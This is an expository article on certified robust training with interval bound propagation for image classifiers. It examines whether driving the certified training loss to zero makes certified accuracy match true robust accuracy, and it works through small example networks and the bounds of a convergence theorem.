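# Does convergence of certified robust training mean that certified accuracy reflects true robustness?

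## What do certified accuracy and true robust accuracy measure?

Certified robust training methods train a neural network so that a computer can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. The usual score for such a network is its certified accuracy, the share of test examples for which the proof succeeds. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take a grid of pixel values, compute a score for each class, and predict the class with the highest score. Researchers began to want proofs when they found that classifiers with excellent results on ordinary images fail on other images that look the same to a person.

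Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network give a wrong answer. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation for why small changes to an image can cause a classifier to mislabel it. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and an adversary can change each input by at most ε. The adversary can increase the sum most by raising inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, each by ε. The sum then grows by ε times the total of the absolute weights. That total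 grows with the number of pixels, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

### The box, the margin and four accuracies

The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any input coordinate. The allowed inputs form a box around the original, called an ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit image. The box is a convention, and only a fairly crude approximation of the set of images that look the same as the original to a person.

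The margin at a point in the box is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network classifies the point correctly if the margin is positive. The worst-case margin is the smallest margin anywhere in the box, and an example is robust at radius ε if its worst-case margin is positive.

True robust accuracy is the share of examples in a particular data set that are robust in this sense at a particular radius. Clean accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly without any perturbation. Attacked accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a specified attack searches the box for a damaging point and finds none. Certified accuracy is the share for which a specified program, called a verifier, manages to prove that the worst-case margin is positive.

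These numbers have a fixed order. A verifier computes a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound is valid, the verifier is sound, and a positive bound implies a positive worst-case margin, so every certified example is robust. If an example is robust, the network is right at every point of the box. An attack then has nothing to find, and the original image, itself a point of the box, gets the right label too. Counting over the data set gives

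certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

None of these implications holds in reverse. When a verifier fails to certify an example, an adversarial example may exist, or the bound may be too loose. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) call a robust example that the verifier fails to certify a false negative, and note that a sound verifier has no false positives. For one MNIST network, they certified 36% of the inputs by running two verifiers in sequence, and the upper bound on true robust accuracy was 48%. The certification gap, which is true robust accuracy minus certified accuracy, is therefore between 0 and 12 percentage points for that network.

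Attacked accuracy, by contrast, can overestimate true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss points that the network misclassifies. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, using an image of the digit "eight" and a radius of 0.1. A strong attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no misclassified point in the box around the image, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a "two". Attacked accuracy would therefore wrongly count this image as robust.

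### Why nobody simply computes the true value

The difficulty comes from the networks' ReLUs. A ReLU is on when it passes a positive number through unchanged, and off when it replaces a negative one with zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function on the part of the box where that pattern holds, and finding the smallest margin there is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns to check.

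Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast, and the NP-complete questions are the hardest of these. No algorithm answers them all in polynomial time unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original argument. In their version, the short proof is the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which a computer can check by solving a linear program. They also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

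Wurm (2024) proved in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust on the box defined here is co-NP-complete. This is equivalent to the earlier statement that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input region that contains an open set.

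This all concerns the worst case, and some networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and in practice their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. But the largest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 has about 230,000 hidden units. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) says that hard verification problems often remain infeasible with reasonable computing resources.

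Verifiers are either complete or incomplete. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether an example is robust. The standard design is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases (such as a ReLU being on or off), computes a lower bound on the margin in each case, discards the cases where the bound is positive, and splits the rest again. An incomplete verifier calculates only one bound, which is quick to compute. If the bound is positive, the example is certified, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

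In practice, complete verifiers can also underestimate true robust accuracy, because people put time limits on them. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image and, when time ran out, tried a relaxed version of the problem. If that failed too, they counted the image as attackable. For one small MNIST network at radius 0.3, they did this for 58 of 10,000 test images, so the certified accuracy they reported could be up to 0.58 percentage points below the true value.

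### Interval bound propagation, step by step

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is an incomplete verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the input box. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) ranks IBP as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation.

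It is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. At the input, μ is the original image and r is ε in every coordinate. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b then gives

new centre = Wμ + b,  new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there for the reason that Goodfellow and colleagues gave. To make a weighted sum as large as possible, raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, and each input then contributes its radius times the size of its weight. Take a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The centre is 2·0.5 − 3·0.2 + 1 = 1.4, the radius is 2·0.1 + 3·0.1 = 0.5, and the interval is [0.9, 1.9]. This is exact: both ends are values that the neuron really takes.

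ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the interval. An interval above zero stays the same, an interval below zero becomes the single point 0, and an interval that straddles zero loses its negative part. IBP then moves on to the next linear layer and continues this way until the output. Each interval contains every value its neuron can take on the box, so the final lower bound on the margin is valid, which makes IBP sound.

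Each step is exact for each neuron taken by itself. A network with a single input is enough to show where an error can still arise.

### A network that IBP cannot certify

Consider a classifier with two classes and one output, where a positive output means the correct class. The output then plays the part of the margin. Let

f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1),

with an original input of 0, so that x ranges over [−ε, ε], and let ε be at most 1. The two ReLU terms are identical and cancel. The output is 0.5 whatever x is, and the example is robust at every radius.

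IBP starts with an input interval of centre 0 and radius ε. Both hidden neurons compute x + 1, so each has centre 1 and radius ε, which is the interval [1 − ε, 1 + ε]. Since ε is at most 1, neither interval goes below zero, and the ReLUs don't change them. The output layer has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0.5, so its centre is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and its radius is |1|·ε + |−1|·ε = 2ε. The minus sign makes the two x terms cancel in the network itself, but IBP takes the absolute value of each weight, so the radii add. The lower bound is therefore 0.5 − 2ε.

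IBP therefore certifies this example only at radii below 0.25. On a data set containing only this example, true robust accuracy at radius 0.3 would be 100% and IBP-certified accuracy would be 0%.

The cause is that IBP carries forward two intervals and nothing else. For the output to reach 0.5 − 2ε, the first hidden neuron would have to sit at the bottom of its interval, where x = −ε, while the second sat at the top of its own, where x = ε. No single input does both. The two neurons move together, but a pair of separate intervals has no room for that fact. (Both ReLUs are on throughout the box, incidentally, so the network is linear there and the on/off patterns of the previous section play no role. The loss comes entirely from ignoring the dependence between neurons.)

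A different set of weights can compute the same function without this problem. A network that outputs the constant 0.5 directly has nothing to cancel, and IBP certifies it at any radius. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a less trivial example of two ReLU networks that compute the same function, with values between 0 and 1 on the interval [0, 1]. IBP finds that range exactly for one of them and returns [0, 1.5] for the other. Networks that compute the same function have the same true robust accuracy, but their IBP-certified accuracy can differ because it also depends on how the weights compute that function.

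Partial cancellation is common, although perfect cancellation is contrived. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows a small two-input network whose worst-case margin is 0.3, so the prediction is robust, while the IBP bound on that margin is −0.6. Some of this looseness is avoidable. With several classes, bounding each class score separately and then subtracting again treats linked quantities as independent. Gowal and colleagues instead merge the subtraction into the last linear layer and bound the difference directly, which is never looser and usually tighter. This does not work for the earlier layers, because ReLUs separate them from the subtraction.

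### Training against an attack and training against a bound

Training sets the network's weights by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score relative to the others. For robustness, the natural target is the worst-case loss, the largest loss anywhere in the box. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) propose choosing the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data. If that average were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on those data. But the worst-case loss is as hard to compute as the worst-case margin, so training has to use a substitute.

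Adversarial training replaces the worst-case loss with a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues find this bound with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss and returns it to the box if it leaves. The network then trains on the point where the attack ends. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best MNIST model kept an accuracy of more than 89%, and their CIFAR-10 model 46%. These accuracies were measured under attack, so they are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. When Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points per image, it kept reaching similar losses, but they conceded that isolated points with a much larger loss could exist. According to De Palma, verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, so they are of little help here.

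Certified training replaces the inner maximum from above. It takes the verifier's lower bound on the margin and evaluates the loss there. The result is the certified loss, and since the loss rises as the margin falls, it is never below the true worst-case loss:

loss at the attacked point ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

The left end of this chain belongs to an actual image, but the right end usually does not. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) stress in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP bounds each neuron independently, so the final bound generally corresponds to no specific perturbation. In the one-input network, reaching that bound would require x to equal −ε and ε at once.

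For two classes, Wang and colleagues use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the margin. This loss has the following values for the one-input network.

| Radius ε | IBP interval for the output | Certified by IBP? | True worst-case loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.3, 0.7] | yes | 0.474 | 0.554 |
| 0.2 | [0.1, 0.9] | yes | 0.474 | 0.644 |
| 0.25 | [0, 1] | no | 0.474 | 0.693 |
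| 0.5 | [−0.5, 1.5] | no | 0.474 | 0.974 |

The function is constant, so the true loss stays the same as the radius grows. The certified loss still increases, entirely because the bound gets looser.

Many recent methods combine the two approaches. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the loss at an attacked point and the IBP loss. This average is a surrogate loss that can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not guarantee robustness. Certificates that a sound verifier issues after training are still valid, because the proof depends only on the final weights.

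With pure IBP training, the loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, and it can be high because the network is fragile or because the bound is loose. Gradient descent lowers the loss without distinguishing between these causes. In the one-input network, shrinking the output weights from 1 and −1 towards zero would lower the certified loss without changing the function or its robustness. In other networks, lowering the loss might remove real adversarial examples, or it might both remove some and tighten the bound.

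Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain conditions, IBP training of a two-layer network reaches zero certified error on its training set. They concluded that certified accuracy then "tightly reflects the true robustness of the network". Does certified accuracy become a faithful measure of true robust accuracy if training drives the certified loss towards zero?

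## What does the convergence theorem for interval training prove?

The theorem of Wang and colleagues requires a wide enough network and a small enough perturbation radius. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the ones people usually try to certify. The theorem adapts a result about ordinary training from *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du and colleagues, 2018), which showed that gradient descent on a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer drives the training loss to zero as long as no two inputs are parallel. Wang and colleagues asked whether something similar holds for the certified loss, which is often hard to reduce in practice.

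### The network, the bound and the data

The network has m hidden neurons, no biases and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ · ReLU(wᵣ·x).

Here wᵣ is the weight vector of hidden neuron r, and its entries start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1, chosen with equal probability before training and then fixed, so training changes only the first layer.

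The training set has n examples. Example i consists of an input xᵢ with d coordinates and a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1, so its margin is yᵢf(xᵢ). Before the ReLU, the IBP interval of neuron r has centre wᵣ·xᵢ and radius ε‖wᵣ‖₁, where ‖wᵣ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If yᵢaᵣ = 1, the neuron pushes the output towards the correct class, and IBP has to assume the lower end of the interval. If yᵢaᵣ = −1, the neuron pushes the other way, and IBP has to assume the upper end. This gives the IBP lower bound on the margin:

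vᵢ = (1/√m) · [ Σ ReLU(wᵣ·xᵢ − ε‖wᵣ‖₁) − Σ ReLU(wᵣ·xᵢ + ε‖wᵣ‖₁) ],

where the first sum runs over the neurons with yᵢaᵣ = 1 and the second over the rest. (The poster for the paper has a plus sign between the two sums, which is a misprint.) The certified loss L is the sum of the logistic losses log(1 + e^(−vᵢ)) over all n examples.

The theorem applies to gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights change continuously over time t. Du and colleagues analysed both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues analyse only gradient flow.

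The theorem also requires every coordinate of every input to lie between ε and 1, and every input to have length at least ξ, for some positive ξ. The important assumption is that, for any two training examples, no point in the perturbation box around one is a multiple of a point in the box around the other. A network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every positive c, so it always puts an input and its positive multiples in the same class. If two such points had different labels, no choice of weights could classify both correctly. The assumption also covers pairs with the same label, because the proof needs all the examples to be distinguishable. It rules out overlapping boxes too, since a shared point is a multiple of itself, so any two training images must differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel.

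### The conditions on radius and width

The theorem involves two more numbers. One is δ, the probability that the random initial weights turn out badly and the guarantee fails. The other is λ₀, which measures how well a random network of this kind can tell the training examples apart (the exact definition comes below). Up to constant factors, the last inequality in the proof gives these conditions:

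ε < δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · n⁴)

m ≥ [ d^1.5 · n⁴ / (δ²λ₀² − ε · d^2.5 · n⁴) ]²

If both hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, IBP training reaches a point where IBP certifies all n training examples.

These formulas differ from the printed theorem in three places. The printed radius condition has n³ where the algebra gives n⁴. The printed width condition has a plus sign in the denominator, which would mean that a larger radius needs a narrower network. The proof and the poster both have a minus sign, and Wang and colleagues remark that the required width grows with ε. The numerator of the printed width condition also has a stray factor δλ₀. Without it, setting ε to zero gives d³n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ⁴), the width they state for ordinary training.

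The theorem has a second upper limit on ε, roughly δλ₀/(d·n²) divided by a logarithm. This limit is far less strict than the first when n is large, and the discussion below does not depend on it.

### The Gram matrix

During training, a change in the weights that raises one example's bound can raise or lower the bounds of the others. For gradient flow, this interaction has a simple form:

dvᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ · sⱼ, where sⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(vⱼ)).

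The number sⱼ is the steepness of the loss at example j. It is close to 1 when the bound is very negative, exactly 1/2 when the bound is zero, and close to 0 when IBP certifies the example by a wide margin. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of vᵢ and vⱼ with respect to the weights, so H is a Gram matrix.

Suppose there are two examples with the same steepness s, and H has 1 on the diagonal and −0.9 off it. Each bound then rises at the rate s − 0.9s = 0.1s, because most of what helps one example hurts the other. The factor 0.1 is the smallest eigenvalue of H. If the off-diagonal entries were −1, the smallest eigenvalue would be zero and training would stop with both examples unresolved. In general, if the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ, the certified loss falls at a rate of at least λ·Σsᵢ². Most of the proof shows that the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero.

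IBP affects the proof through the gradients. If the interval endpoint that IBP uses for neuron r is positive, the gradient of vᵢ with respect to wᵣ is a corner of the box around xᵢ, up to sign and the factor 1/√m. The corner depends on the signs of the entries of wᵣ, so it differs from neuron to neuron. Each hidden neuron behaves as if it were trained on its own perturbed copy of the image. This is why the assumption about parallel points has to hold for entire boxes, not only for the original images.

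The number λ₀ is the least eigenvalue of the average of H over all random initialisations. Du and colleagues had shown that its counterpart in ordinary training is positive when no two inputs are parallel, and Wang and colleagues extend the argument to the corners. In a wide network, H at initialisation is close to this average because it is a sum over many independent neurons. A width of order (n²/λ₀²)·log(n/δ) makes the least eigenvalue of this initial H at least 3λ₀/4 with high probability.

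### Why the matrix barely changes

H changes during training mainly when a ReLU switches on or off, which happens when one of the interval ends in the formula for vᵢ crosses zero. If no weight vector moves further than R from where it started, each interval end moves by at most (1 + ε)·√d·R, because the coordinates of the inputs are at most 1. A neuron can therefore switch only if one of its interval ends started within that distance of zero. The centre of the interval, wᵣ·xᵢ, starts as a normal random number with standard deviation at least ξ, so its chance of landing in a narrow band is at most proportional to the band's width divided by ξ. So if R is small, few ReLUs switch.

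The interval endpoint also includes the term ε‖wᵣ‖₁, which has no counterpart in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues require this term to be small compared with the band, which gives the second limit on ε. The printed limit, √(2d)·R divided by a logarithm, is too loose. The absolute values of d standard normal numbers add up to about 0.8d, so the limit should be nearer R/√d. The corrected limit is still much less strict than the main one for any training set of realistic size, so the error doesn't invalidate the theorem.

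Adding up the possible changes over all n² entries of H, Wang and colleagues find that H moves by at most a constant times d^1.5·n²·R/(ξδ), with high probability. They then choose R so that this equals λ₀/4:

R = c·δλ₀/(d^1.5 · n²), with c = √(2π)·ξ/384.

As long as every weight vector stays within R of its starting point, the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least 3λ₀/4 − λ₀/4 = λ₀/2.

How long do the weights stay that close? Each example pulls on a given weight vector with a force of order 1/√m, so according to the proof no weight vector moves faster than n/√m. It takes at least R√m/n to cover the distance R, and the bound on the least eigenvalue therefore holds up to time

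t = c·δλ₀·√m/(d^1.5 · n³).

This time window gets longer as the network gets wider, since each neuron then has less work to do. (The speed limit ignores the length of the inputs, which can be as much as √d under the stated assumptions. Including it shortens the window by a factor of about √d and lowers the permitted radius by the same factor.)

The earlier theorem by Du and colleagues has no such window because it uses the squared loss, whose gradient shrinks exponentially as the network fits the labels. The total distance that the weights travel is therefore finite, and the guarantee holds for all time. With the logistic loss, reaching zero would require infinitely large margins, so the weights have to keep growing and eventually leave the region that the proof covers.

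### How fast the certified loss falls

Wang and colleagues describe the convergence as linear in their abstract, which in optimisation means that a quantity shrinks exponentially over time. Their proof contains an exponential bound on L, but one step replaces the sum of the squares sᵢ² with the sum of the sᵢ, as if the squares were larger. This is wrong because every sᵢ lies between 0 and 1, which makes the squares smaller.

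This matters when the loss is small. The steepness of the logistic loss at an example is then nearly equal to the loss itself, so the total loss falls at a rate proportional to its square. A quantity that does so shrinks like 1/t. Exponential decay that continues for ever is in fact impossible here. No entry of H can exceed d(1 + ε)², whatever the weights are, and it follows that

L(t) ≥ 1 / [ 1/L(0) + n·d·(1 + ε)²·t ].

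The slower rate agrees with *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018), the paper that inspired this part of the proof. In its theorem, the number of training steps for a loss of this type grows in proportion to 1 divided by the target loss. If convergence were exponential, the number would grow only with the logarithm of that quantity.

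The theorem does not need the exponential, and a short argument can replace the faulty step. While IBP fails to certify some example, that example has a steepness of at least 1/2, so the total loss falls at a rate of at least (λ₀/2)·(1/2)² = λ₀/8. The loss cannot go below zero, so this situation can last for a total time of at most 8L(0)/λ₀. When IBP certifies every example but the total loss is still above log 2, the sum of the squared steepnesses is at least L²/(2n), and this situation can last for a total time of at most 6n/λ₀. The loss therefore drops below log 2 by time (8L(0) + 6n)/λ₀, provided the window lasts that long. Wang and colleagues' estimate is 4L(0)/λ₀ plus a logarithmic term. Their bound on L(0) already contains a term of order n/δ, so the conditions on ε and m change only in their hidden constants.

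### What the network has reached at that point

The threshold log 2, about 0.693, is the loss of an example whose bound is exactly zero. All the terms in the total are positive, so if the total is below log 2, each term is too. Then every vᵢ is positive, and IBP certifies every training example at radius ε. Wang and colleagues start from this result in their remark about true robustness.

Under gradient flow the loss never increases, so once it falls below log 2 it stays there, and the examples stay certified even after the time window ends. The proof does not show that the loss goes to zero, because that would require extending the analysis beyond the window.

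Another result appears to fill this gap. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied models whose output scales by c^k when all trainable weights scale by c, for some fixed order k. They proved that once the total logistic loss of such a model is below log 2, gradient flow drives the loss to zero while the weights grow without limit. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) states the same threshold as a mean loss below (log 2)/n.

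Lyu and Li wrote about ordinary margins and did not discuss interval bounds. But vᵢ has the property they require, because doubling all the first-layer weights doubles both wᵣ·xᵢ and ε‖wᵣ‖₁, and therefore vᵢ. The order is k = 1, for which their result gives a loss that shrinks like 1/t and weights that grow like log t. If their result carries over to interval bounds, the two theorems together imply that training from a random start brings the certified loss to zero. This would be slow, since each tenfold reduction in the loss takes about ten times as long as the one before. For networks with ReLUs, Lyu and Li's proof also covers only gradient flow, not ordinary training with finite steps.

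### Why more width cannot rescue a large radius

In ordinary training, a wider network always helps the proof, because the time window grows and the initial loss does not. IBP training breaks this pattern. At the random start, the interval ends lie far apart, and their contributions add up over all m neurons. Wang and colleagues bound the initial certified loss by a multiple of

n·√m·d·ε/δ + n/δ.

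The growth with √m is real, and it is possible to compute the average starting value of vᵢ exactly. Half of the neurons, on average, sit at the lower end of their intervals and half at the upper end, and flipping the sign of wᵣ leaves its distribution unchanged. After the terms that cancel have gone, the average over random initialisations is

average vᵢ = −ε·d·√m/√(2π),

for every input. With d = 784, ε = 0.04 and m = 80,000, this is about −3,500.

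The network's actual margin is far less fragile than that. To first order, an adversary can lower the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. At random initialization, these derivatives have a standard deviation of about 0.7 at any width, and their absolute values sum to about 440 over the 784 pixels. With ε = 0.04, the margin can fall by at most about 18. Almost all of the initial certified loss therefore comes from the looseness of the bound, which increases with width.

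The time needed for training is proportional to the initial loss divided by λ₀, so for large m it grows like √m. The time available, the window, also grows like √m. Making the network wider lengthens both, and the comparison between them comes down to

ε·n·d/(δλ₀) < δλ₀/(d^1.5 · n³),

again without constants. Moving everything except ε to the right gives the radius condition, with n³·n = n⁴ in the denominator. If the condition holds, a large enough m takes care of the remaining term n/δ, and this determines the required width. If it fails, no width is enough for the proof. Wang and colleagues call this essentially different from ordinary training and a possible limitation of IBP.

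This is only a possible limitation, because the condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary. The argument doesn't work at a larger radius, but training might still succeed there.

### The size of the permitted radius

Suppose a training set has n = 1,000 images the size of MNIST digits (d = 784), with δ = λ₀ = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to 1. Then d^2.5 is about 1.7 × 10⁷, n⁴ is 10¹², and the radius condition permits a radius of 6 × 10⁻²⁴. MNIST benchmarks typically use radii between 0.1 and 0.3. Even the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, 1/255, is more than 10²⁰ times the permitted radius.

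The next table shows how much this depends on the details.

| Version of the condition | Permitted radius |
|---|---|
| n³, as printed | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| n⁴, as the algebra gives | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| n⁴, with the length of the inputs included in the speed limit | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| n⁴, with λ₀ = 392 in place of 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The last row uses the largest possible value of λ₀. At a small radius, no diagonal entry of the average Gram matrix can be much above d/2 = 392, and the smallest eigenvalue of such a matrix never exceeds its smallest diagonal entry. So the permitted radius is tiny for any data. The constants are unlikely to raise it much, since the proof multiplies the right-hand side by √(2π)·ξ/3072, which is at most 0.023 for 784 pixels between 0 and 1.

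The required width is just as extreme. As ε goes to zero, it is d³n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ⁴), or about 5 × 10⁴⁰ neurons for the same example. For ordinary training with the squared loss, the corresponding formula from Du and colleagues, n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), gives 10²⁵.

Theorems of this kind generally require enormous networks. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, used the proof assistant Lean to check a related theorem about ordinary training, for a smooth activation function and the squared loss, and calculated the required widths, constants included. The theorem requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training points, and between 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32. Zhu's numerical estimates of the quantity corresponding to λ₀ were between 0.05 and 0.09 for these small random data sets, so the example's value of 0.1 is not unreasonable. Unrealistic widths are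 thus common to the whole approach, but the IBP theorem also limits the perturbation radius in a way that no increase in width can remove, and this limit is specific to it.

### The experiment on two digits

Wang and colleagues also trained networks of this type on the MNIST digits 2 and 5, using stochastic gradient descent for 70 passes through the data. The widths ranged from 500 to 80,000, the most that their graphics card could hold. They kept the radius fixed throughout each run, although practical IBP training usually increases it gradually from zero.

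At the same width, IBP training ended with a higher training error than ordinary training. At ε = 0.04, the paper describes the error as far away from zero even with 80,000 neurons. The marks on the plot's error scale go up to 0.04, so this error is a few per cent. A second plot covers ε from 0.04 to 0.2 for networks with 2,000 and 5,000 neurons. At the larger values of ε, training got stuck at an error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing between the two digits.

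Wang and colleagues conjecture that λ₀ becomes very small when the perturbations are large, and that extra width cannot make up for this. They report no measurements of λ₀, but the conjecture is reasonable because the boxes come closer to containing parallel points as they grow. Once they contain such points, the theorem no longer guarantees that λ₀ is positive.

They also say that the results match the theorem, but the match is only qualitative. Training fails at large radii, and more neurons do not help. The smallest radius in the experiment was 0.001, roughly twenty orders of magnitude above the theorem's limit for 1,000 images, and MNIST has more images than that of these two digits, which lowers the limit further. Every run was therefore outside the theorem's range, so the theorem does not predict whether any of them would succeed. The failures at large radii could come from a starting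 bound that is too loose for training to repair, which is the cause the proof points to. They could also come from too little training time, from the finite steps, or from a real conflict between fitting these images and making the interval bounds positive. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### Deeper networks

Wang and colleagues left deeper networks for future work, and nobody appears to have published an extension to them since. Mao and colleagues cite the theorem in their later work on the theory of IBP, but they analyse how tight the bounds are, not whether training converges.

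For ordinary training, Du and colleagues published their two-layer theorem in October 2018, and about a month later, in November, Zou and colleagues proved convergence for ReLU networks of any depth. Their theorem requires a width that grows with the 26th power of the number of examples and the 38th power of the number of hidden layers, but it doesn't require a limit on the perturbation radius because ordinary training has no perturbations.

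With IBP, depth makes the problem at random initialization worse. When a layer has m inputs and random weights of size about 1/√m, the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to about √m, so the layer multiplies the interval radius by roughly that factor. The initial bound would be of order −ε·d·m with two wide hidden layers, compared with −ε·d·√m with one. If the time window still grew only like √m, the time needed would outgrow it, and the permitted radius would shrink as the network got wider. Extending the theorem to deep networks would probably require different initial weights or a much smaller radius at the start of training.

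## Why does zero certified error make the two accuracies agree, and how far does that reach?

Wang and colleagues conclude that, once training has converged, "the certification by IBP accurately reflects the true robustness". Their reasoning takes one sentence. Written out, it is an argument about the training set at the training radius ε:

1. IBP is sound, so certified accuracy is never above true robust accuracy.
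2. After convergence, IBP-certified accuracy is 100%.
3. No accuracy can exceed 100%.
4. Therefore true robust accuracy is also 100%, and the certification gap is zero.

The argument is valid because true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and 100%, so it must be 100% when certified accuracy is. The same reasoning works one example at a time. The certification gap counts the examples that are robust but that IBP fails to certify, so the gap is zero if IBP certifies every example.

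This argument doesn't depend on the number of layers, how loose the intervals are, or how the weights were obtained. The convergence theorem supports only the second premise, by predicting that IBP will certify every training image. Anyone with a trained network can check this directly by running IBP on those images. If IBP certifies them all, the network's two accuracies agree on them, even at a radius far above the theorem's limit.

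### When the certified loss is small but not zero

The argument also has a version for training that stops early. If IBP fails to certify an example, its lower bound v on the margin is zero or negative, and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−v)) is then at least ln 2, about 0.693. The other examples contribute at least zero. So if a share u of the examples is uncertified, the average certified loss is at least u·ln 2, which gives

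certification gap ≤ uncertified share ≤ average certified loss / ln 2.

An average loss of 0.07 allows at most 10.1% of the examples to be uncertified, so the gap is at most 10.1 percentage points. An average loss of 0.01 limits the gap to 1.4 points. At 0.693 or above, the inequality allows a gap of 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The theorem's threshold for certifying the whole set is a total loss of ln 2, which is an average of about 0.000012 over the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

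The loss floor of ln 2 for an uncertified example does not depend on the number of classes. With several classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + Σ e^(−vₖ)), where vₖ is the lower bound on the correct class's lead over class k. An uncertified example has at least one vₖ at or below zero, so that term of the sum is at least 1 and the loss is at least ln 2.

The inequality is often far from exact, because equality requires every uncertified example to have a bound of zero and every certified example to have a loss of zero. The one-input network from the first section, f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1), has a certified loss of 0.644 at ε = 0.2, so the inequality shows only that the uncertified share is at most 93%. IBP certifies the example, so the real share is zero. Counting the uncertified examples is therefore better than inferring their number from the loss, and it takes no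 more computation. An attack can further tighten the limit on the gap, because any example it breaks is not robust and cannot belong to the gap.

The inequality means that when training reaches a low certified loss, the gap between the two accuracies must be small on the same data. This holds only for a loss evaluated at the verifier's own bound, not for a surrogate loss.

### What equal accuracies leave open

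Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so the two accuracies can agree even when the certified bound is loose. At ε = 0.2, the IBP bound on the one-input network's margin is 0.1, while the true worst-case margin is 0.5. Both are positive, so both accuracies are 100%.

Even a certified loss close to zero does not make the bound tight. Multiplying the output weights and bias of that network by 100 raises the IBP bound to 10 and the true margin to 50. The certified loss drops from 0.644 to about 0.00005, but the bound is still a fifth of the true margin, and the difference between them has grown from 0.4 to 40. This matters late in training, because in Lyu and Li's result the loss goes to zero while the weights grow without limit, so some of the fall in the loss may come from scale alone.

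Agreement at one radius also does not guarantee agreement at another. For the original one-input network, the certification gap is zero at radius 0.2 but 100 points at radius 0.3, where the certificate fails although the network is still robust.

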